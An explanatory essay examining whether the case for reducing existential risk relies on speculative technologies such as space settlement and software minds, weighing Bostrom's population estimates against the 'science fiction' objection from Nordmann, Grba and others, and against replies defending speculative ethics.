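# Does the Case for Reducing Existential Risk Depend on Speculative Technology?

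## Where do space settlement and software minds enter the case for reducing existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Hazards that might cause such a catastrophe include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes and AI systems with badly chosen goals. Since the early 2000s, a number of philosophers, several at Oxford, have argued that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should make preventing these catastrophes a very high priority, perhaps the highest.

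Part of the case for reducing existential risk concerns people now alive, but most of it concerns people who might live later. When counting those future people, some writers include two technologies that do not exist, space settlement and software minds. Space settlement would mean large, self-sustaining populations living beyond Earth, in the solar system or around other stars. A software mind would be a mind with experiences that runs on a computer, whether copied from a brain or built as an AI system. Critics have called this science fiction. The technologies have several roles in the argument, and how much the criticism matters depends on the role.

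### The basic argument

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013), the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, quotes a thought experiment from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why extinction would be so bad. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild, Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the last one per cent of deaths would also remove nearly all of the history that might have followed.

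A little algebra turns this into a rule for comparing actions. Let p be the probability of an existential catastrophe and V the expected value of the future if none occurs, and count whatever follows a catastrophe as worth nothing. As things stand the future is worth (1 − p) × V. An action that lowers the probability by an amount Δp raises this to (1 − p + Δp) × V. The difference is the worth of the action:

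expected value of the action = Δp × V

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If V were the value of ten billion lives, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth ten million lives in expectation, even though the action would most probably make no difference to anyone. The larger V is, the smaller the cut in risk needed to justify a given effort.

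V needs some care. It is an average over everything that might happen after humanity avoids the catastrophe in question, and that includes another catastrophe fifty years later. A figure for how many people *could* live is therefore not yet a value for V, since somebody still has to say how likely such a future is. (Where a catastrophe leaves survivors, V shrinks to the difference between the future they lost and the one they get.)

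### The total view and longtermism

Counting later lives requires a view about whether it is good that they take place. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so extra happy lives add value. A happy person who will exist only if humanity survives then counts as a gain, just as a person saved by a doctor does. Bostrom's calculations use a simple version of this view. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists.

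Many people reject that last assumption. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of the six billion people then alive would live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, sudden extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each of them on average. Bostrom puts this loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view preventing extinction is very important, but not more important than everything else.

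Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism roughly as the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and that the effects that count may lie thousands or even millions of years away. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the bolder claim that impact on the far future, meaning everything after about the next hundred years, is the most important feature of our actions today.

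People often hold the total view and longtermism together, but neither implies the other. Someone could accept the total view and still think that nothing we do now has predictable effects in a thousand years, in which case longtermism would give no guidance. Greaves and MacAskill adopt the total view as a working assumption, then argue that their conclusion still holds when it is relaxed in several ways. But their argument needs the empirical premise that the future is very big and that we can affect it. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, begins with the same premise, that an astronomical number of people could exist in the ages to come.

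### What a delay would cost

*Astronomical Waste* argues that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars now shining on empty space to support people with good lives. Each year before such a civilisation spreads therefore means that some good lives that could have been lived never will be.

Bostrom estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. He assumes that it has about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars and that its inhabitants would be software minds. On one estimate, a star with a planet-sized computer attached could power 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer, so each star could support about 10^25 minds, and the whole supercluster about 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about 10^38 potential lives,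 or 10^29 every second.

Bostrom also offers a version without software minds. If an average star could sustain 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10^13 fewer lives. He says the exact numbers do not matter for his purpose so long as they are huge.

Even the biological version depends on space settlement, because it measures what is lost by postponing settlement. Bostrom mentions a much larger published figure, at least 10^46 lives per century, but declines to rely on it because no known mechanism comes close to what it would require. His own figure assumes only technology that someone had at least outlined in print, which is a real restriction, though a published outline is still far from a working device.

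The paper also argues that safety should come before speed, since any delay we could cause would be brief compared with the lifespan of galaxies. Later writers have mostly focused on safety. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Its topic page *Astronomical waste* notes that authors now typically use the phrase for the loss from failed expansion rather than the loss from delay. The two losses need different arithmetic, because lives per second is a rate and V in the formula is a total.

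### Three estimates of the total

Ten years later, Bostrom gave three totals in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Some are in lives and some in life-years, where a life-year is one year of one person's life. Confusing the two units produces an error of a factor of a hundred.

The smallest estimate concerns Earth alone. Bostrom follows Parfit in supposing that the planet stays habitable for another billion years, and adds that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. A billion people for a billion years makes 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 life-years. At a hundred years per life, that is 10^16 lives, or ten thousand trillion. This estimate includes no space settlers or software minds, and its population is well below today's, but it does require humanity to survive for a billion years. How long Earth will stay habitable is open to dispute, though a shorter period would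 not change the total much. In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney supposes, on what he calls extremely conservative terms, that civilisation ends when the brightening Sun makes Earth too hot for complex life. He still allows some 500 million years, which would halve the total.

Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10^34 life-years for biological people across the reachable universe, meaning every region that travellers from Earth could in principle get to. His inputs are the reachable distance, the density of ordinary matter, the share of that matter in stars, and the assumption that one star in a thousand has a planet on which a billion people could live for a billion years. These give about 3 × 10^19 stars and so 3 × 10^16 such planets, each contributing 10^18 life-years, the same as Earth. The total is about ten thousand trillion times the figure for Earth alone, and all of that increase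 depends on space settlement.

The largest of the three estimates is for emulated minds. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, describes the more likely route, which is to make a detailed three-dimensional map of a brain's network of neurons and then run that structure on a powerful computer. An emulated person would think faster on a faster computer and might experience a year in an hour, so this estimate counts *subjective* life-years, meaning years as the mind experiences them. Bostrom reuses the figures of 10^42 operations per second for a star and 10^17 for a brain, and assumes that stars last five billion years on average. One star then supports 10^25 minds for 5 × 10^9 years, or 5 × 10^34 subjective life-years. The total for all the reachable stars is at least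 10^54 subjective life-years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

| Who lives, and where | Life-years | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological people on Earth | 10^18 | 10^16 |
| Biological people across the reachable universe | 10^34 | 10^32 |
| Emulated minds across the reachable universe | 10^54 (subjective) | 10^52 |

A single star running emulated minds would yield about as many life-years as biological people would across the entire reachable universe. Software minds account for the larger of the two jumps in the table. The estimate with software minds, 10^52 lives, is also the one that people tend to repeat. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), a blogger defending the argument, uses it in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* to illustrate how many people the future might hold.

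Bostrom mentions "as yet unimagined technology" only when he discusses estimates larger than all three of these, for civilisations that operate near the absolute limits of physics. The 10^54 figure depends on technology that people have imagined in some detail but have not built.

Even with the Earth-only total of 10^16 lives, the formula gives a hundred million lives for lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (Δp = 10^-8, and 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8). Bostrom also runs the sum with a 1 per cent chance that the 10^52 figure is right, which gives a far larger answer. However, he moves from saying that Earth has the *potential* for 10^16 lives to saying that the *expected* loss in a catastrophe exceeds 10^16 lives. That step holds if larger futures are likely enough to make up for all the ways in which humanity might die out early. Someone who rules out the larger futures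 would need to multiply 10^16 by the chance that humanity lasts the full billion years.

Later estimates divide the future along the same lines. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold*, considers an Earth-bound future, several kinds of space settlement, and then digital persons. The table that Greaves and MacAskill take from his work gives 10^14 future lives for an Earth-bound humanity that lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, 10^36 for a biological civilisation across the Milky Way, and 10^45 if that civilisation includes digital life. The Milky Way figure for biological people is ten thousand times Bostrom's for the whole reachable universe, mostly because Newberry assumes that settlement lasts ten trillion years and supports far more people. These estimates depend too heavily on their inputs to be treated as measurements, but both Bostrom's and Newberry's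 grow when they assume space settlement and digital minds.

### Other jobs the technologies do

Critics usually focus on how space settlement and software minds increase what is at stake. Both also appear at three other points in the case, and a doubt about one of these need not apply to the rest.

Space settlement and software minds may make humanity safer later on. V depends on how many people live at a time and on how long humanity lasts, which in turn depends on background risk, the chance of existential catastrophe that remains in each later century whatever we do now. Bostrom thinks this chance might become very low. Once there are many self-sustaining colonies, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone. A civilisation at technological maturity, his term for capabilities close to the most that is physically possible, would also have fewer dangerous inventions left to discover, and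 superintelligent advisers to help it foresee dangers. Background risk matters even to someone who counts only the 10^16 lives on Earth. If only space settlement can lower the risk per century enough for humanity to last a billion years, that estimate depends on space settlement too.

The technologies may also enter through the definition of existential catastrophe, which settles what counts as one before any expected value is calculated. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His categories included "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop into what he called posthumanity. The corresponding category in the 2013 paper is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. He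 adds that a mature civilisation could presumably settle space on a large scale using self-replicating probes, and could create whole brain emulations. It need not do these things, so long as it could quickly develop the means if it chose. A peaceful and prosperous humanity that stayed on Earth for a billion years and never acquired such capabilities would, by this definition, have suffered an existential catastrophe.

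Space settlement and software minds may also be hazards themselves. Bostrom thinks that most of the biggest existential risks come from future technology, and he worries about some uses of the same inventions that raise his estimates of how many lives the future could hold. Emulated minds could copy themselves without limit until they were living at subsistence level. Rival colonisers could use up resources in a race across space. Machines without consciousness could replace people, leaving a rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy the wealth. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a related problem with minds that have very strong claims to resources. Ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, but respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

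Advanced computing enters the case in two separate ways, as a source of danger and as something that enlarges the stakes. A superintelligent machine with the wrong goals, one of the dangers on Bostrom's 2002 list, could kill people without having any experiences. Someone who is certain that no computer could ever be conscious has a reason to remove the 10^52 lives from V, but that belief alone doesn't make the machine harmless. Pandemics and nuclear war are dangerous even without software minds or space settlement.

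## What does the "science fiction" objection claim?

People who call the case for reducing existential risk science fiction may be making any of several complaints, which often need separate replies. Some complaints are about the evidence for space settlement and software minds, or about the mistakes people make when they have little evidence. Others are about the motives and priorities of those who write about the far future.

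### Probabilities without evidence

An objector can accept the arithmetic behind V, the expected value of the future, and still ask where the probabilities come from. People usually estimate a probability from a record of similar cases, as an insurer does, or from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does when predicting an eclipse. A technology that nobody can yet describe has no record, and nobody knows which theory to apply to it. Any probability assigned to it is therefore a guess, and an expected value calculated by multiplying that guess by 10^52 lives is no more reliable than the guess itself.

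In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) applies this objection to machines that equal or surpass human intelligence. He writes that their arrival would be a unique event, so forecasters have no precedents to check their predictions against, and that researchers have not even agreed on what intelligence is. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that without more insight into intelligence such speculations "will remain in the realm of science fiction" and cannot guide policy. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, argues more broadly that expected-value methods are hard to justify under uncertainty and take the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science.

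People can sometimes judge the chances of a unique event. The first Moon landing was unique, but engineers could judge its chances from rockets they had already flown and physics they already knew. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much anyone can say about the parts of a technology. It is very hard to answer when an estimate relies on "as yet unimagined technology", but weaker against whole brain emulation, which people have at least outlined.

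Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning anything the laws of nature do not rule out, from what is technically possible, meaning anything humans can build. He thinks many promises about new technology go from the first to the second without argument. He also criticises a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so we should consider the possibility that intelligent machines will arrive within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as claiming that we should take something seriously simply because we are not certain it is impossible. He compares it to the creationist demand that schools teach creationism because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely.

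He is right that ignorance is not evidence for a technology, but it is not evidence against one either. Bostrom was arguing against the assumption that AI is impossible or thousands of years away. Someone who declines to give a probability, and then plans as if the technology will never exist, is in practice using a probability close to zero, which also needs a reason.

### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the 2000s, people were debating whether everyone would have a right to radical life extension and how to protect privacy against mind-reading machines, because nanotechnology might one day make such technologies possible. Nordmann found the same error in many of these debates, which he calls "foreshortening the conditional". A writer begins with "if"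 and a possible invention, then stops treating the invention as merely possible and concludes that one of its consequences needs attention now.

His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some advocates suggest that anyone who questions the research today is already complicit in people's deaths. That follows only if the research can succeed within some relevant period, which nobody has shown. The premises "if A happens, B will follow" and "A is possible" imply only that B is possible. To conclude that we should prepare for B now, we would also need to know how likely A is and what the preparation would achieve.

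Nordmann contrasts this with climate change. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if warming continued, they asked whether warming really would continue and whether anyone could stop it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

The same slip is easy to make with Bostrom's estimates. If humanity would otherwise settle the reachable universe and fill it with emulated minds, extinction now would prevent 10^52 lives. Someone who quotes 10^52 as the number of lives at stake has dropped the "if". Bostrom came close to this in his step from potential to expected lives on Earth, but he keeps the "if" for the larger figure by giving it a 1 per cent chance. The complaint about grammar doesn't apply there, though an objector can still ask where the 1 per cent came from.

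*If and Then* also makes an argument that would hold even if there were good evidence for the 1 per cent. Nordmann claims that we cannot really imagine ourselves as something other than we are. I can picture playing the piano better because I know how practice would get me there. When people try to picture a better kind of human being, he thinks, they list separate functions such as memory, strength and lifespan and increase each one, as if they were improving an appliance. If he is right, we cannot safely count an emulated mind as one good life of ordinary length, because nobody knows what that life would be like. He probably overstates the point, since people often make sensible choices about lives unlike their own, as parents do for their children. Still, the less a mind resembles ours, the less reason we have to assume that its life is worth the same.

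He does not object to far-fetched scenarios as such. Descartes imagined a demon who deceives our senses, and philosophers learned from the scenario without believing it. Defenders of work on the far future emphasize this concession because they say such work can also clarify concepts and values.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing, because each event helps to explain the next. But every added detail is one more thing that has to turn out as described. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is always a mistake, because whenever both events happen, each one happens.

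A story about software minds might have five steps: scanners map a whole brain in enough detail, engineers build computers powerful enough to run the map, the running model behaves like the original person, it has experiences, and people choose to create enormous numbers of such minds. If each step is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it (a figure used only for illustration), each seems likely on its own, but the probability of the whole story is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. If the minds must also spread to other stars, and that has a 50 per cent chance given the other steps, the probability falls to about 8 per cent.

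People also tend to make the opposite mistake of underestimating outcomes that can come about in many different ways, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) note, citing earlier work by Tversky and Kahneman. They think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better and better AI systems, is one of these outcomes. If there were three independent routes to software minds, each with a 17 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 42 per cent. But real routes would probably share some steps. If all of them require that a computer can have experiences, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be higher than the chance that a computer can have experiences.

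The conjunction fallacy is therefore a reason to distrust particular scenarios more than the general idea of a large future. The claim that far more people will live later than live now is more probable than any one account of how they will live, including the accounts that produce figures like 10^52. But a sceptic's picture of the future can be just as detailed. For humanity to stay on Earth for millions of years with roughly today's technology, every attempt at something more ambitious would have to fail or stop.

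### Attention to present problems

Nordmann also treats ethical concern as a scarce resource. People have limited time, money and worry, and whatever they devote to remote possibilities is unavailable for present problems. He writes that while ethicists discussed machines that might read minds, doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes alter a patient's movements and mood. Nordmann and Rip (2009) repeated the warning to nanotechnology researchers in *Mind the gap revisited*, asking that work on the ethics of their field not become "speculative ethics".

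In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach apply the argument to longtermism. They point out that money spent preparing for future pandemics cannot also be spent treating today's diseases. They think it would be absurd for governments to devote a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids, but accept that we should clearly devote some. They also imagine a billionaire who has invested in a dangerous technology and fears regulation. The billionaire might draw attention away from harm the technology is already doing by promoting thinkers who worry about the distant future.

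The asteroid example makes this a dispute about how much to spend on each problem. The objector's main premise is that present problems would make better use of the resources, which longtermists deny. The objector could defend that premise by arguing that the remote possibilities are too improbable to deserve the money, but that again requires evidence. The objector also has to show that one kind of work takes resources from the other. Kaspersen and Wallach say it is much harder to fund research on AI applications that harm society today, but they give no figures. Some hazards also concern both sides. Grba names nuclear weapons and pandemics among the urgent risks that make grand promises about AI look cynical, and people who study existential risk want to prevent those too.

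Bostrom, by contrast, has complained that scholars neglect human extinction. In 2013 he reported that a database of academic papers held 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. But how neglected the subject appears depends a good deal on the search term. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, describes a similar search in March 2020 that found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide and 138,280 on "extinction". The last figure is inflated because psychologists use the word for something else.

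### Religion

Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, quotes Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and writer on technology. Lanier refused even to call the disagreement over dangerous AI a debate. "People think it is about technology, but it is really about religion," he said. In his view people were turning to metaphysics to cope with being human, and were dramatising their beliefs with a story about the end of days. Grba suggests that in many such stories one could replace "superintelligence" with "deity" and leave the meaning unchanged. (He also argues that a techno-utopian ideology shapes the whole field, a charge that matters more for the definition of existential risk.)

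Bostrom would accept part of this. He opens *The Future of Humanity* by observing that the subject has traditionally belonged to theology, and that people have often projected their hopes and fears onto it. He complains that they have rarely tried to hold correct beliefs about it. The profile also gives Lanier some biographical support. Bostrom pays for membership of Alcor, a company that will freeze his body in the hope that someone can later revive him or upload his mind. A friend from his student days traced his interest in science to a desire to live forever.

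The complaint starts from the premise that these beliefs offer comfort and meaning. People hold on to comforting beliefs whether or not they are true, so the sincere belief of intelligent people is weak evidence here. That is reasonable, especially where there is little other evidence to correct a hopeful guess. But it doesn't show that the technologies are impossible, just as a patient's longing for a cure doesn't show that no cure exists. AI researchers also have interests that could affect their beliefs, since they benefit when the public is calm about AI.

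### Does resemblance to science fiction count against an idea?

People can make all of these arguments without the words "science fiction". The phrase encourages a quicker inference, that we can ignore an idea because it resembles a film or a novel.

An idea's resemblance to science fiction makes it less probable only if ideas that fail appear in fiction more often than ideas that succeed. Novelists have written about Moon rockets, video calls, robots and time machines, and almost any proposed technology now resembles some story. If novelists had described nine in ten of the inventions that later worked and nine in ten of those that never did, we would learn nothing about an idea's chances from finding it in a novel.

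Grba gives a better reason for suspicion. An invention in a story has to make sense only within that story, and popular fiction can make certain ideas so familiar that engineers and scientists stop considering alternatives. A reader may find software minds plausible only because they appear in so many films. That is a reason to discount the feeling of plausibility and look for other evidence. The statistician I. J. Good, who first formally set out the idea of an intelligence explosion, remarked that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

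### Past dismissals and failed forecasts

Both sides appeal to history. Defenders of the objection can point to a panel of leading AI researchers that met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes the panel's members as sceptical of the radical views of "futurists and science-fiction authors". The members doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control over AI systems would occur. The group that studied these concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

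But the panel did not dismiss the subject entirely. Its members thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 per cent certain of safety for the next fifty years. His colleague Bart Selman, however, remembered the topic being treated as interesting but academic because it was "not going to happen". In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that warnings from outside the field had seemed too alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within about five years, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

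Others had not changed their minds by 2015. Oren Etzioni, a participant in the panel according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, called fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Another researcher compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought AI was "eons away", and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, expected it no sooner than 2070.

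Some of these judgements were about timing. Etzioni saw no reason AI could not arrive in a million years, but he said that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like it within five to ten years. Within ten years, hundreds of millions of people were using systems that hold conversations and write computer programs. He may have meant something more demanding, but the forecast now looks wrong. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that machines able to describe the content of an image would need at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs, though Poggio replied that it did not understand what it saw.

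Khatchadourian adds two older cases. Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had shown that atoms store vast amounts of energy, called hopes of using that energy "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Sceptics point to past forecasts about technology that were too optimistic. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth meeting on AI thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. After two decades of hopes, funding and interest collapsed in the first of several "AI winters". In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill argued that thousands of people could be living in large orbiting colonies before the end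 of the century, but nobody has built such a colony.

Nordmann gives a smaller example of how such forecasts go wrong. In 2002 completely immobilised patients could spell out words through a brain–computer interface at 2 bits per minute. Four years later they had reached 40 bits, or about five letters, per minute. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020, which did not happen. Two measurements can support almost any date. Suppose people speak 150 five-letter words a minute. If the patients' speed grew twentyfold every four years, they would have caught up by about 2013. If it grew by 38 bits per minute every four years, they would not catch up until the 2630s.

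We can't learn from either list how often experts are right to dismiss an idea, because people choose the examples for being memorable. Suppose that experts reject a thousand strange proposals and ten of them later work. A writer could fill a page with those ten, even though the experts were right 99 per cent of the time. To estimate how often experts are right, we would have to list the rejected proposals without knowing how they turned out, and then count how many worked.

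Failed forecasts can mislead too, since a technology that misses its date may still arrive. Machines did learn to use language, several decades after the Dartmouth summer workshop. The examples also concern different technologies. Progress in AI makes it harder to dismiss the risk from powerful AI systems, but it doesn't show that people will ever live around other stars or that a computer can have experiences. Similarly, the fact that O'Neill's space colonies were never built isn't evidence about AI.

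## Can this work be defended as conceptual clarification?

A philosopher can describe an unlikely world, without predicting it, to find out what people value or what follows from a principle they already hold. Defenders of work on the far future use this point to answer the charge that such work is science fiction. The defense applies to only some of that work, and an argument from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* helps to show its limits.

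Bostrom claims there that, on the total view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay in space settlement of over ten million years. People who accept the total view should therefore put safety before speed. He doesn't spell out the calculation, but a simple version gives his figure. Suppose a settled civilisation would create value at a steady rate of r per year, and its resources would run out T years from now. If p is the probability of a catastrophe that prevents settlement, settling at once is worth (1 − p) × r × T. A slower and safer course, which lowers that probability by Δp and postpones settlement by D years, is worth (1 − p + Δp) × r × (T − D). The two courses are equally good when

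D = (T × Δp) / (1 − p + Δp)

The denominator is a probability and can't be more than 1, so D is at least T × Δp. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and Δp is 0.01, D is at least ten million years.

### What improbable cases can teach

The answer does not depend on the rate r. It makes no difference whether a star supports 10^25 software minds or ten billion biological people, because the two courses of action lead to the same kind of civilisation and differ only in how probable it is and when it begins. Someone who is certain that no computer will ever have experiences can therefore accept the same exchange rate between risk and delay. This result is surprising, given how much software minds add to Bostrom's estimates of the total, and we can reach it without a forecast.

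The calculation can also reveal a disagreement about whose lives count, even between two people who think humanity will never leave Earth. On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive today, a civilisation that begins in ten million years is worth nothing, since everyone alive today will be dead. Bostrom estimates that extinction would take 40 years of life from each of them, so cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth 0.4 years each, or about five months. If faster progress would bring medicines that add more than five months to the average life, people who hold this view should prefer it to that reduction in risk.

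Philosophers often use invented cases in this way. Bostrom once made the moral case for conquering ageing through a fable about a kingdom terrorised by a dragon, as Khatchadourian recounts, and the argument doesn't depend on dragons being likely. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, gives three reasons for speculating about technology: it can bring out values that people would otherwise overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions that nobody was asking. Bostrom's comparison raises such a question, because people who want a better future often assume that they should want it sooner, and may never have asked how much safety they would give up for that.

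However, extreme cases are limited in what they can show. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson accepts them in foundational moral philosophy only to the extent that a principle is supposed to apply in extreme circumstances, and he thinks that assumption needs its own justification. A person might agree, from experience with accidents and hospitals, that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, and still doubt that the same rule covers 10^52 lives.

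Longtermists who use Bostrom's larger totals can't reply that these populations are only illustrations, because they apply the total view to them as real possibilities. Their critics can therefore use far-fetched cases too. If the total view has unacceptable implications for enormous populations, that is a reason not to rely on it when counting them.

### Roache's reply to Nordmann

Nordmann complained that speculation uses up ethical concern that present problems need. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, reconstruct her main argument in three steps. Some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very good. We ought to find out which are which, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones, and this takes ethical analysis. We therefore ought to give ethical consideration to future possibilities.

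Roache thinks that people speculate constantly, since anyone who makes a plan compares several futures, most of which never happen. Her larger examples are embryo selection, developed in response to genetic disorders, and carbon capture, developed in response to global warming. In both cases, somebody had to imagine a solution and judge it worth having before it existed. If ethicists waited until a technology was about to arrive, they could only deal with its consequences. Roache concludes that the issue of speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists and scientists should concentrate on whatever would produce the most value.

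King and colleagues accept that some remote possibilities deserve attention, but object that we can't use Roache's argument to identify which ones. Because there are infinitely many possibilities and few ethicists, they think it is sensible to choose the possibilities that matter most and are most likely to happen. They add that genetic disorders and global warming were already real problems when people began to imagine solutions, so neither example supports work on problems that may never exist.

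Roache resists using likelihood as a test, and gives two cases in which people take improbable outcomes seriously. One is a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs were worried, not that they were right to be. A rule against any activity with a non-zero chance of catastrophe would end chemistry, since a new compound could conceivably destroy the ozone layer.

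Roache's other case is a child trapped in a cave. Most of us would want a rescue team to go in even if it probably wouldn't find the child alive. This is a better example, but probability still matters, because the rescuers have a reason to think a child is in this particular cave. They wouldn't search every cave in the country just because a child might be in one.

Roache's own conclusion also seems to reintroduce probabilities. She points out that cost–benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough, but such an analysis still requires a figure for the probability. She has a good argument against ignoring a possibility merely because it is improbable, but she doesn't give a way to compare it with other possibilities when nobody knows how improbable it is.

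Two cases in *Speculative Ethics* suggest that early ethical work can be useful or harmful. One is the Human Genome Project, which spent five per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In a 1999 lecture, the geneticist Francis Collins imagined a patient in 2010 who takes genetic tests and receives preventive drugs based on the results. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010, but King and colleagues think the early ethical work was beneficial anyway, because it led to suitable guidelines and legislation.

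Early speculation about nanotechnology turned out less well. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny self-replicating machines that might turn the whole world into "grey goo". The image dominated public perception of the field for years, and Drexler later wished he had never used the term. King and colleagues think it probably took attention away from questions such as whether nanoparticles are toxic.

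The genetic work may have succeeded because it needed little of the forecast to be true. A law against insurers misusing genetic information is useful as soon as genetic tests exist, even if there is never a patient like the one Collins described. Preparations for grey goo would be useful only if someone could build the machines. By the same standard, work on pandemics or nuclear war is more likely to be useful than work on how to govern other galaxies.

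### Explorative philosophy

The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald agreed with the critics that much of the ethics of nanotechnology rested on speculation. To settle the dispute, he proposed in 2010 that people stop calling such work ethics of nanotechnology and treat it as explorative philosophy, which would draw on three older fields. Philosophers could use hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to examine what people mean by their visions of the future and what the visions reveal about them. They could use philosophical anthropology to ask what it is to be human, and epistemology, the theory of knowledge, to ask what kind of knowledge anyone has about the future.

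An explorative philosopher reading *Astronomical Waste* might ask why Bostrom thinks of starlight falling on empty space as waste, or what he takes a person to be when he counts software minds as people. These are good questions even if no one ever settles other star systems.

Grunwald attaches two conditions to this. People who speculate must make clear what sort of knowledge their assumptions rest on, and their work can never count as applied ethics. The second condition seriously constrains the case for reducing existential risk, because Bostrom wants to change what people do, and donors have used arguments like his to decide where to give. Under Grunwald's proposal, a philosopher could explore the ten-million-year delay freely but could not present the result as advice.

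The Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* makes a similar proposal. Its example is a pill that is completely safe and completely effective against fatigue. Considering whether a surgeon should have to take it may teach us whether a new ability creates a new duty. It won't settle what a hospital should do about any actual drug, which will have side effects and work better for some people than for others. *Speculating about technology in ethics* concludes that idealised technologies can yield "theoretical knowledge, not practical recommendations", and that the more someone has to guess about a technology, the more closely they should keep to theory.

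This may be too strict. A true principle is also true in practice, and someone who has learned from Bostrom's comparison that they care more about safety than speed has learned something they can act on, though they still have to find out which actions improve safety.

### What physics can establish in advance

Bostrom's argument also contains claims about what is possible. Drexler's method, which he calls exploratory engineering, gives defenders stronger support for these claims than conceptual clarification does. An exploratory engineer uses well-understood physical laws to work out whether a device that nobody can yet build would function if built. The engineer prefers simple designs to efficient ones and leaves wide margins for error. The result is a lower limit on what future engineers could achieve, since they would presumably find better designs.

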